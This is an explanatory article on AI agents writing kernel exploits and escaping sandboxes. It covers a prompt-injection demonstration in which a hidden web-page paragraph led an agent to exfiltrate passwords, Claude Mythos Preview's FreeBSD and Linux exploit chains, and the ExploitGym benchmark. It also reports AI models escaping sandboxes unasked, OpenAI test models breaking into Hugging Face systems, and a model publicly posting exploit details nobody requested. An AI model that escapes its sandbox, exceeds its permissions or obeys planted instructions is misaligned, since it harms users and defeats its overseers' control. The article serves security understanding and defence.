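# Can attackers use AI agents to write kernel exploits and break out of sandboxes?

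## The question, and how kernels, exploits and sandboxes work

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, in a loop until it has finished a task. Programmers run coding agents on their own computers, where the agents read files, install software and execute commands. In 2026 the same kind of agent also became able to write attacks on the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and devices, and enforces the limits on every other program. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions an agent can reach. It usually depends on the limits the kernel enforces, so attacks on the kernel matter to anyone who runs a coding agent.

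PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a demonstration from November 2025, showed an agent in Google's code editor following instructions hidden in a web page. In the demonstration, a programmer asks the agent on a laptop to add a payment feature and gives it the address of an online guide. A paragraph halfway down the guide, in type too small for a person to notice, tells the agent to gather passwords and code from the project and send them to a certain address. The agent complied. The editor had a setting meant to keep the agent away from the password file, but it covered only the editor's own file reader, and the agent opened the file with an ordinary terminal command instead.

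Security people call such planted text prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its owner's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness, and recommends limits outside the model that hold no matter what it has read. Attacks do happen, though it is easy to overstate how common they are. Google's researchers searched stored copies of public websites for planted instructions and found some malicious attacks, along with pranks and attempts to sway search results, SecurityWeek reported.

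The remaining defence is the sandbox, which has to guard both files and network, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. An agent with open network access could send out SSH keys (files that log their holder in to other computers), and an agent with open file access could easily undo the network limits. If the sandbox guards both, the hidden paragraph achieves little unless it can also get the agent to break the sandbox, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the kernel that enforces it. Until recently, that required a rare kind of specialist. The experiments and incidents of 2026 show how much of that specialist's work agents can now do.

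### Three situations

Reports about AI and hacking often mix up three situations, and a result from one of them says little about the others.

An attacker may use an agent to write an exploit, a program or input that uses a flaw to gain unauthorized access. The attacker picks the model, pays for it and runs it on their own machine, so the agent's sandbox is no obstacle. From this situation we can learn how much skill and money an attack still takes. The best figures so far come from laboratories. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, put the cost at about $1,280 per exploited flaw in a search that OpenAI ran.

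An attacker may also take over an agent that belongs to someone else, as in the case of the payment guide. The damage then depends on whether the sandbox holds and on what the agent can reach even if it does. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, point out that such an agent runs code by design. The attacker therefore skips the usual first hurdle of a break-in, which is getting any code to run on the victim's machine. However, the attacker can't choose the model and has to work with whichever one the victim uses, with its developer's filters against misuse in place. The hacking contest Pwn2Own opened a category for this situation in Berlin in 2026. According to Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, an entry had to start from something the contestant controlled,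 such as a web page or a code repository, and end by crossing a security boundary. Merely getting the model to say something improper did not count. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three of the coding agents on offer.

An agent can also break out without an attacker, because the quickest way to finish its task, or the only way it has found, lies outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* mentions Claude models that "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The most serious case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports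 that the agents used a kernel flaw to raise their privileges during the incident. Such cases are relevant to what an agent will do unasked and whether anyone will notice in time.

The three are easy to confuse because the same skill can serve in all of them. But if a model writes a kernel exploit for a researcher, with its filters off and the flaw described in the prompt, that doesn't show that a web page could steer it into doing the same on a stranger's laptop. And an agent that can't write an exploit can still leak every file its sandbox lets it read.

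### Kernels, system calls and root

Programs use the disk and the network card through the kernel. To open a file, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks which user the program is running for, compares this with the file's permissions, and either opens the file or returns an error. On Linux the administrator's account is called root, and the kernel skips almost all of these checks for it. A program with root's rights can therefore read and change nearly everything on the machine, while an ordinary user's program can read that user's documents but little that belongs to anyone else.

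On a laptop, an agent without a sandbox needs no exploit to steal the owner's source code, browser data and SSH keys, because it runs under the account that owns them. Root matters when a sandbox or other control gives the agent fewer rights than its owner.

Kernels are exposed because they have to accept requests from every program, including hostile ones. Most are also written in C, which suits hardware well but is "often prone to security issues", according to the *Security Model* of gVisor, an open-source sandbox. Any program allowed to make a system call can reach a mistake in the code behind it. The consequences can extend far beyond that call, because the kernel keeps its records of who is root and which program may see which files in its own memory, and anyone who can write to that memory can change the records.

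Linux can let a program be root inside a container while withholding most of root's power over the machine outside. Marchand and colleagues gave their agents this kind of root at the start of most tests. Becoming root on the host, the computer that runs the sandbox, is a far larger step.

### From flaw to attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone do what the software should prevent. A simplified textbook example shows the several stages between a vulnerability and an attack. In this example, a kernel routine copies a name supplied by a program into a 64-byte space, but its author forgot to check the name's length.

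Someone first has to find this bug. A person or an agent may notice the missing check while reading the code, or a fuzzer, a tool that feeds software malformed input until something crashes, may hit it. The next step is to trigger the bug by making an input that reliably reaches the faulty routine with a name that is too long. If the name has 70 bytes, the last six overwrite whatever was stored just past the space reserved for it. The machine then usually just crashes, which inconveniences its owner but is of little use to an attacker.

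The hard part is turning the crash into control of memory. The attacker arranges for something valuable to lie just beyond the space and chooses the six bytes accordingly. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a progression from a small initial error to increasingly strong abilities, such as reading and writing memory at will. Mitigations, which are defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them, mostly act at this stage. Many systems place the kernel at a random address each time they start, so that the attacker does not know where its code and data are. Another common defence puts a secret value next to sensitive data on the stack, a region of working memory, and stops the program if the value has changed. Getting past such defences may take a second flaw, such as one that reveals an address. An attack that uses several exploits in sequence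 is called an exploit chain.

An exploit that controls kernel memory can quickly escalate a program's privileges by changing the record of its rights to make it root. The program can then access data that was previously off limits. Exfiltration, which means sending the data out without permission, still requires a route to the outside, but that route may be a legitimate one. Anthropic describes a case in which planted instructions made Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The sandbox had to allow that service's address, so nobody needed to break the sandbox.

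Experiments cover different parts of this path. Wang and colleagues give the agent an input that triggers the flaw, and stop once the agent has read a secret it could get only by running code with rights it should not have. Marchand and colleagues start the agent inside a container with a working command line. Neither experiment requires the agent to get data out past a defender who is watching. The theft of passwords through the payment guide skipped to the last two stages and used no kernel flaw.

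### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

The most useful thing to know about a sandbox is how much of the host's own machinery the program inside it still uses.

| Kind of sandbox | What the program shares with the host | Where an escape can begin |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, plus any files and network the rules allow | A gap in the rules, or a flaw in the host's kernel |
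| Container | The kernel | A careless setting, a flaw in the container software, or a flaw in the host's kernel |
| User-space kernel | The host's kernel, but only through a short list of calls that the sandbox makes itself | A flaw in the user-space kernel, followed by one in the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | The processor, the hypervisor and the simulated devices | A flaw in the hypervisor, a simulated device or the host kernel code behind them |

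Whatever the owner deliberately passes in, such as a project folder or a network connection, is exposed in all four.

Process restrictions are rules that the host's kernel applies to a particular program, such as limiting it to certain folders or blocking network access and certain system calls. Coding agents on laptops often run this way, including OpenAI's Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. But the program still makes system calls to the same kernel that enforces the rules. According to gVisor's documentation, such a program is "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor's developers are promoting an alternative, but this point follows from the architecture. They add that a system-call filter works well only when it is tailored to one program. That is hard to do for a coding agent, which compiles, installs and debugs whatever its task requires.

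A container gives a group of programs their own view of files, processes and network, but all their system calls still go to the host's kernel. Much local tooling for agents relies on Docker, the best-known container software, because it is fast and compatible with almost everything. Marchand and colleagues say that large companies running models for customers typically choose stronger isolation.

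gVisor itself is a user-space kernel: an ordinary program that plays the part of a kernel for the software inside the sandbox. When that software asks for its own process number, gVisor looks the number up in a table it maintains and answers, and the host's kernel never receives the question. Some requests do oblige gVisor to make calls of its own to the host, but it never passes one straight through. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most errors of the 64-byte kind. To get out, an attacker would have to exploit gVisor and then the host's kernel, which have no code in common. The price is that a program cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor has not rebuilt.

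A virtual machine goes further by simulating a whole computer that runs its own complete kernel. The hypervisor isolates this guest system from the host. gVisor's documentation calls virtual machines "the gold standard" of isolation but notes that they need extra memory and time to start. MicroVMs such as Firecracker reduce both this overhead and the security risk by simulating very few devices.

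Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw from 2016, illustrates the difference between a container and a virtual machine. If two threads of a program interfered with each other at the right instant, the kernel let the program write to memory that it had permission only to read. If an agent in a container on an unpatched laptop exploits this flaw, it corrupts the laptop's own kernel. The container's boundaries exist only as entries in that kernel's records, so the agent can then become root on the laptop. In a virtual machine, the same exploit works just as well, but it corrupts the guest's kernel. The agent becomes root on a simulated computer that contains only what the owner put there, and the host's kernel receives none of the malicious calls. Marchand and colleagues therefore make their test safe by running every container inside a virtual machine, so that an agent that escapes its container is still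 confined.

A flaw like Dirty Cow stays inside a virtual machine, but the host has flaws of its own, and an agent can look for those too. An engineer at a security firm asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to escape from an ordinary virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) counts three escapes, but the first only crashed the host. The other two worked. The agent got out through flaws in the host's networking library, the software that simulates devices and the part of the host's kernel that supports virtual machines. Against Firecracker, it froze the host but did not get out.

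### Five questions to put to every case

Headlines about AI exploits can describe very different achievements in nearly the same words. Five questions help to tell them apart.

1. Did the agent find the flaw, or did someone supply it? Wang and colleagues supply it. Marchand and colleagues plant a known weakness and normally leave the agent to work out which one. The hardest case is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. An n-day, which they have disclosed but which not every machine has a patch for, is easier, and for many attackers it is quite enough.

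2. Were the mitigations on? Wang and colleagues ran tests with and without standard defences and found that the defences cut success substantially without ending it. Real machines vary as well. The host in the Trail of Bits test ran with its kernel's protections against processor flaws switched off, although the agent's attempt to profit from this came to nothing.

3. How much did people help? Someone chose the target, wrote the instructions and decided when to stop. The Trail of Bits engineer's main job during the run was to restart the computer when it froze. That is help of a sort, but it takes no skill in writing exploits.

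4. What did it cost, and for what unit? OpenAI's $1,280 spreads a bill of about $1.2 million over the flaws that its agents managed to exploit. In the container tests, many runs cost about a dollar, but that is the price of one attempt, successful or not. The two figures do not belong on one scale.

5. Who checked the result, and how? Most tests hide a secret text, a "flag", where only a successful attacker can read it. The flag proves that the agent got in, but not by which route. While building their test, Marchand and colleagues caught models reaching it by four routes that nobody had intended, two of which used default login credentials. Wang and colleagues therefore have a second AI agent read through the record of each attempt, and that judge can make mistakes too. When the flaw is new, there is better evidence to be had: the maintainers of the software can confirm it and publish a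 patch.

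## Claude's exploits for the FreeBSD and Linux kernels in early 2026

### Earlier work, 2023 to 2025

Language models were already gaining root on Linux machines in 2023, mostly by finding careless settings and vulnerable programs, which is much easier than taking control of kernel memory. That year researchers began testing hackingBuddyGPT, a program that gives a model an ordinary user's account on a virtual machine and lets it type commands. Each machine had one weakness that could lead to root. *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo exploited between 33% and 83% of the weaknesses, depending on the hints it got and how the program kept track of earlier steps. Professional testers exploited 75%. Llama3, a model that people could run on their own computers, never exceeded 33%.

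In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan described finding a flaw in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of the kernel's code for sharing files over a network and asked it 100 times to look for use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it back, when something else may already occupy it. Heelan wanted to see whether o3 would find a flaw that Heelan already knew about, which it did in only one run. But the output of the other runs included a report of a similar flaw that was new to Heelan. About one report in 50 was useful. o3 had no tools, so it couldn't run the code or test its idea, and it didn't produce an exploit. Heelan told fellow experts that such models would make them more efficient, not replace them.

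### One FreeBSD flaw, two exploits

By March 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was both finding kernel flaws and writing exploits for them. On 26 March FreeBSD (2026), the project behind a free operating system for servers, announced a flaw in its kernel and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" with finding it. Carlini is a security researcher at Anthropic. The flaw, listed as CVE-2026-4747 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, was in code that checks who is sending requests to a network file server. The FreeBSD developer markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, noted that the kernel copied up to 400 bytes of an incoming message into a much smaller space. This is very close to the textbook mistake of copying data without checking its length, and it had been in the code for 17 years.

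*MAD Bugs* (2026), by the security firm Calif, reports that at 9:45 a.m. on 29 March the firm's staff asked Claude to develop an exploit for the flaw. By 5 p.m. they had a program that attacked a FreeBSD machine over the network and gave them a root command line. Calif rounds this to eight hours. Nobody was at the keyboard for much of the day, and Calif estimates that Claude worked for about four of those hours.

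Claude started with the security notice, which names the faulty component, and could set up a virtual machine with the vulnerable version and attach a debugger. The staff also pointed it to an earlier FreeBSD exploit in a neighbouring folder as a model for opening a remote command line. Claude still had to get past several obstacles. For instance, the attack did not fit into one network message, so Claude spread it over several and kept the server running in between. It also miscalculated memory locations at first and corrected them using crash records.

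Calif published all 44 messages that its staff typed. None contains exploit code, and many only tell Claude to carry on, ask it a question or request a better write-up. Of the few that mattered more, one told Claude to work in stages and get each one right before starting the next. Others rejected ideas that would have worked only for someone who already had access to the machine, or only on a server with altered settings. Rejecting those ideas requires knowing what a real attack looks like, which far more people know than how to write a kernel exploit. Claude also helped the staff by getting them to test on a virtual machine instead of the container they had wanted, and by using a common debugging technique whose name they had never heard.

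One reader commented under the post that this was "equivalent to what was done in the 90s", and the reader has a point. Calif notes that this version of FreeBSD did not place its kernel at a random address, and that the compiler had put no secret value next to the memory in question, so the attacker did not have to get past either of these standard defences. The attack also requires a kernel module that FreeBSD does not load by default, so not every FreeBSD server was exposed. FreeBSD is inconsistent about whether the attacker must first log in. It says that clients can trigger the overflow without authenticating, but in its statement of impact it refers to an "authenticated user". The developer who wrote the fix wrote "unauthenticated", and Anthropic agrees.

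Calif believed this was the first remote kernel exploit for which an AI had both found the flaw and written the attack, but Claude had produced one earlier. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026), a record made public in June, Carlini's message to FreeBSD is dated 19 March, ten days before Calif began, and includes a working remote exploit. Carlini had tested it on a fresh machine but still felt uneasy, because it seemed that somebody would have caught such an old and simple flaw.

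On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview had both found the FreeBSD flaw and written the exploit. Anthropic was giving this new general-purpose model only to selected partners. The researchers put the software and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, started the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and gave it a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. For FreeBSD, they also asked for exploits, to tell which flaws were serious. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model produced a complete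 exploit without human intervention after the first request.

Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos Preview's work with that of an outside company, evidently Calif, which had used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and needed to guide it. The comparison is useful because the flaw was the same, but it is loose because Mythos Preview also had to find the flaw, while Opus 4.6 already had the notice. The messages also show only how much guidance Opus 4.6 received, and it may have needed less.

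### Root on Linux

Linux was a harder target because it randomizes the kernel's address and its other defences usually limit what an attacker can do with a single flaw. Carlini and colleagues ran several thousand scans of the Linux source code, and the model found a number of flaws that let an attacker write outside the permitted memory. An attacker could trigger many of these over the network, but the model could not turn any of them into a working remote attack.

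Claude could go from an ordinary user's account to root on a machine where it was already running programs. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two, three or sometimes four flaws to do this. In one case, it used the first flaw to learn where the kernel was in memory, the second to read an important record, and the third to write to memory that the kernel had already freed. It also arranged for the right object to be in that memory when the write happened. Carlini and colleagues state that the exploits in their report worked with all the target's defences switched on.

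An agent in a container starts from much the same position, so local exploits like these are the ones that threaten sandboxes. Not every one is a sandbox escape, though, since a sandbox may block the system calls an exploit needs.

Most of the Linux flaws were still secret in April, so Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method on old ones. They gave the model a list of 100 known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025, and it picked out 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to write a root exploit for these succeeded, without any help after the first prompt. Carlini and colleagues describe two of the exploits in detail.

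In the first, the original flaw let a program change single bits of memory it should not have had access to. Changing one well-chosen bit is enough for an exploit. The kernel's record for each page of memory includes a bit that controls whether a program may write to that page, and the model found a way to flip that bit for a page belonging to a program that always runs as root. The exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000.

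The second exploit began with a flaw that let a program read kernel memory one byte at a time, which is not enough to take control. Linux has a defence that stops programs that try to copy data out of many sensitive areas. The model worked out which areas the defence did not cover, collected the addresses it needed from them, and used another flaw to take control. This took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

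Both figures cover only showcased successes, not failed attempts. More than half of the attempts worked, so if the failures cost about as much as the successes, the true cost per exploit is less than double. That is still small compared with the wages of a specialist, who according to Carlini and colleagues would historically have needed days to weeks for each flaw. The cost of finding a new flaw is harder to state, because nobody can know beforehand which run will find one. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50.

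There are two reasons to be careful with the tests on old flaws. Both published exploits need a permission that ordinary users don't have on most hardened machines. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the flaws; in a few other cases, the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit those flaws. The authors reply that it wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws, and that some of those exploits needed no special permission, but readers could not check this in April.

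Carlini and colleagues expect defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious to lose much of their value, because attackers can run thousands of copies of a model to do the tedious work. They distinguish these defences from hard barriers, among which they count address randomization. This seems right but incomplete. In the exploit chains they report, the model got past address randomization by using one extra flaw, so the strength of that barrier depends on how many such flaws are left to find.

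### Browsers, virtual machines and people without training

A browser runs each web page's code in its own restricted process, and the operating system adds further limits. In the April report, Carlini and colleagues write that in one case Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into an exploit that escaped both sandboxes. They also describe a web page that would let an attacker write directly to the operating system's kernel as soon as a victim opened the page.

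It is less clear here than for FreeBSD how much people contributed. In one passage, the authors describe the escape from the browser sandbox as the model's own work. In another, they say the model found the flaws and built the first stage by itself, and staff then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity", adding a sandbox escape and a kernel exploit. The authors published no technical details because the browser makers had not yet released fixes.

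People have often read too much into the results of Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser. Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and came part of the way in 29 more. But the target was a stand-in for the process that runs this engine, without the browser's sandbox or its other layers of defence. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that these attacks would not have let a website take over anyone's computer. The successes also clustered around two flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, and with those two patched the model generally made only partial progress. The comparison between the two models is still valid because both faced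 the same reduced target, but the number of successes is a very poor measure of the danger to Firefox users.

Virtual machines held up better than browsers. Mythos Preview found a flaw in an unnamed product that runs virtual machines. The product is written in a language meant to prevent memory errors, but software that deals with hardware needs some exceptions, and the flaw was in one of them. It let a hostile guest write to the host's memory. An attacker could easily have used this to crash the host, but the model could not produce a working escape. The product may have been Firecracker, the microVM software. On the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a Firecracker flaw that fits the description, and Anthropic lists it among Claude's finds, but the match is a guess. AWS warned that the Firecracker flaw could in principle allow code execution on the host.

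Anthropic's researchers had also asked an early version of the model to break out of a test container and send a message to a colleague, Sam Bowman. It worked out an exploit in several steps, reached the internet and sent an email, which Bowman received, according to Understanding AI. The model then posted details of the exploit on public websites, which nobody had asked for. The escape is evidence of the model's capability, since the researchers had requested it. The posting is more worrying because it is evidence that the model might take such actions without being asked.

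According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The report doesn't give the number of engineers who tried, how often they failed or what they attacked. They were also professional programmers with access to a restricted model. Even so, the account is consistent with Carlini's own messages to the Linux and FreeBSD maintainers, which later became public. Carlini, a well-known security researcher but not a kernel developer, admitted not fully understanding one Linux exploit and being "way out of my depth" on a proposed fix. In these cases, a person could get a working kernel exploit without being able to explain it.

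### What outsiders could check

When the April report appeared, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it counted. Anthropic was asking the public to trust it about nearly all the rest, and it had a new product to promote. The programmer Simon Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution to be justified this time because credible security professionals had begun giving similar warnings.

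Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were hard to verify, and offered two kinds of support. Professional reviewers had assessed 198 of the model's reports and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues also published fingerprints of several unreleased documents. Each fingerprint is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can feasibly find a different document that produces the same code. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it existed in April. Until then the fingerprint is evidence of very little because, as the paper notes, the file behind it could be empty.

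They answered the objection that the model merely applied old techniques by saying that most human attackers do the same. This is a fair reply if the question is how much damage such a model could do. The comment about the 1990s fit the FreeBSD exploit, which they themselves call relatively straightforward. It could not settle whether the Linux exploit chains were real, but later disclosures help answer that question.

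In March, Carlini reported two more FreeBSD kernel flaws. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026) shows how Claude combined them to gain root access from an account with almost no privileges on a standard installation. FreeBSD announced fixes for both flaws on 21 April, crediting Carlini and Claude each time (FreeBSD, 2026; FreeBSD, 2026). The credit doesn't specify which Claude model was used, and in *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, the developer cracauer@ wondered whether it was a publicly available one or Mythos Preview.

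Two Linux exploits became public on 17 August, both from the weeks before the April report. The first, in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC · torvalds/linux* (2026), used a single flaw to gain root access from an ordinary account on a pre-release version of Ubuntu, a popular kind of Linux, with its normal protections on. Carlini told the maintainers on 23 March that nothing about the exploit program had been checked except that it worked. Three days later, in *futex* (2026), the Linux maintainer Peter Zijlstra wrote a fix and noted that "his LLM found" the problem.

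The second is a chain of three flaws, described in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CM0TCREP · torvalds/linux* (2026), dated 29 March. Two of the flaws reveal addresses, and the third allows a write to kernel memory. The chain made an ordinary user root in about 20 seconds, without any special permission. Carlini ran it on a kernel built from recent source code with one extra option switched on, rather than on a system that people had installed. Neither record names the Claude model, and neither can be matched directly to the April report because the fingerprints are of a different type. Still, the chain is just the kind that Carlini and colleagues claimed, and it reached the Linux maintainers nine days before that claim.

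A later exploit worked on systems closer to those in everyday use. On 12 May Carlini reported a flaw that had been in Linux for more than five years. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PVD37V09 · torvalds/linux* (2026) reports that Claude's exploit for the flaw gained root on several releases of Ubuntu and Debian, on Fedora and Alpine, and on Rocky Linux after a disabled feature was turned back on. Each attempt succeeded only 10% to 25% of the time, but the program could retry and usually succeeded within a minute or two. It needed some adjustment for each version, which Carlini also had the model do.

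The totals have also grown. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to open-source projects by 2 November, of which the projects had patched 629, about one in eight. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. These figures cover all Claude models, and a finding could count as valid even if somebody had already reported the flaw, the maintainers didn't intend to fix it, or nobody had written an exploit for it.

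There is much less evidence for the browser exploit. Carlini and colleagues promised to release the documents behind their fingerprints within 135 days of reporting each flaw to its maintainers. For any flaw reported by 7 April, that deadline had passed by the end of August. In November, the catalogue on Anthropic's dashboard listed no chain of browser flaws, but the dashboard covers only open-source software, so a chain against a closed-source browser would not appear there.

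## The ExploitGym test of turning known flaws into exploits

The exploits that Anthropic described in April were mostly successes it had selected, and outsiders couldn't tell how many other attempts had failed. ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, tests every model on the same list of flaws and counts the failures too. Academics designed the test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models it compares, commented on the design and helped with some of the runs. A harder test was overdue, since Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that the leading models were scoring close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them.

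### What the agent gets and what it must do

The test contains 898 real flaws, all of which the software's maintainers had already patched. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs and code libraries, 185 are in Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, and 193 are in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, the compiled software, a short description and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch, which would show where the mistake was. The agent then has two hours to write an exploit that runs code with rights it should not have and reads a secret text called the flag.

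The agent works in its own container and attacks a separate target. It can experiment on its own copy of the software first and reset the target whenever an attempt goes wrong. On the kernel tasks, the target is a virtual machine that runs the agent's program under process restrictions. The flag is on a disk that the program can't read even if it becomes root within its sandbox. An agent that solves a kernel task has therefore also escaped from a sandbox, though only into the virtual machine around it.

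The kernel flaws come from two sources. Some are from kernelCTF, a Google programme to which researchers submit working kernel exploits, so these flaws are known to be exploitable. The exploits come with detailed write-ups, which may have been in a model's training data. The rest are from syzbot, an automatic service that looks for kernel crashes. Some of the syzbot flaws may be impossible to exploit, so no agent could be expected to score 100%.

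### Why one check was not enough

An agent may capture the flag through a different flaw from the one in the task, so ExploitGym counts an exploit as a success only if an AI judge finds that it used the intended flaw. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 120 through the intended flaw.

Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the given flaw was useless and searched the code for another, in a few cases by running a fuzzer. Leaving these cases out is right for comparing models on the same task, but an attacker can use any flaw that works, and the two models are almost level by number of flags. The published kernel results count only the intended flaws, so the agents may have broken out of the kernel sandbox more often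 than reported.

The judges were fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 58 records by hand, and GPT-5.5's verdicts matched theirs on all of them. Claude Opus 4.6's matched on 56, and in the other two it accepted an unrelated flaw as the intended one. Both judges assessed the runs of most models, and people settled disagreements, but only a Claude judge assessed the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If that judge erred as often there, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not count, which is too few to matter.

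### Results with the defences off

In the main test, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard mitigations and, for most models, the developers' misuse filters. The costs and times below are averages over all 898 tasks, including failed ones.

| Model | Successes (of 898) | Kernel successes (of 193) | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | not published | 102 |
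| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | $34.55 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | $25.43 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | $21.76 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $9.02 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | $3.40 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $6.39 | 118 |

Mythos Preview solved about a fifth of the tasks on ordinary programs and a fifth of those on V8, but only 6% of the kernel tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 11% of the kernel tasks, not far below its rate elsewhere. Epoch AI's description of Mythos Preview as "much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits" is true of the total but not of the kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 had 22 successes and Mythos Preview had 12, although this is a small sample.

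Wang and colleagues give several reasons why the kernel is harder to exploit. All programs on a machine share the kernel's pool of working memory, so other programs keep disturbing the memory layout an exploit needs. Many kernel flaws appear only when two operations overlap at the right instant, and the attacker only partly controls the timing. An exploit for one version or configuration may fail on another. When an attempt crashes the kernel, the agent learns very little about what went wrong.

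Including failed attempts, GPT-5.5's whole run cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 per success. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that anyone can download, cost less than a fifth as much per task, but in May it succeeded so rarely that each success cost about $1,430. These figures cover all kinds of target. A kernel exploit presumably cost more than average, since kernel successes were rarer.

Some failures had causes other than a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped, which also explains its low cost. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though these were tests for approved research. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's usual filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of the attempts before the agent used any tools, and none of the other attempts reached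 exploitation. The researchers used their ordinary prompt, so the result is little evidence of how well the filters would work against someone who disguises the request.

Sources disagree about whether all models received the same instructions. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the results, states that all models received identical prompts. According to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. It is unclear how much this helped.

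### What the defences cost an attacker

Wang and colleagues then turned the mitigations on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. The kernel had two mitigations, which hinder attackers in different ways.

Address randomization means the attacker must first learn an address, typically through a second flaw, or find a method that doesn't need an address. Either way, the exploit needs more steps, and each extra step can fail.

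The second defence limits user namespaces, the Linux feature that lets a program be root inside a sandbox while remaining an ordinary user outside it. As root inside the sandbox, a program can set up its own networks and attach file systems. This makes the kernel run code that ordinary users can't normally reach, which exposes any flaw in that code to attackers. If the machine's owner stops ordinary programs from creating user namespaces, even a skilled exploit writer may be unable to reach such a flaw. However, some container software needs the feature.

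Wang and colleagues found that turning on both defences cut GPT-5.5's kernel successes from 22 to 8 and Mythos Preview's from 12 to 3. GPT-5.4 kept its only kernel exploit, and Opus 4.6 lost its only one. Across all models, a third of the kernel exploits survived, a larger share than the 23% for V8 and 15% for ordinary programs, though the numbers are again small.

With the defences on, the best agent exploited 8 of the 193 kernel flaws, or about 4%. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because the researchers did not retry tasks that a model had failed with the defences off. Some of the lost exploits would also have failed on a second try without the defences, so the drop may overstate the defences' effect. The results don't show whether randomization or the limit on user namespaces did more.

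Some of the agents that beat randomization overwrote settings in the kernel's memory. Others used side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. Carlini and colleagues had counted randomization among the hard barriers. Judging by ExploitGym, randomization is a useful obstacle, but the best agents can sometimes get around it within two hours.

### More time and newer models

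The two-hour limit is arbitrary, and both leading models often reached it. In a separate run with six hours per task, Mythos Preview reached 204 successes, and its total was still rising at the end. Opus 4.6 finished with 16, nearly all of them from the first half hour.

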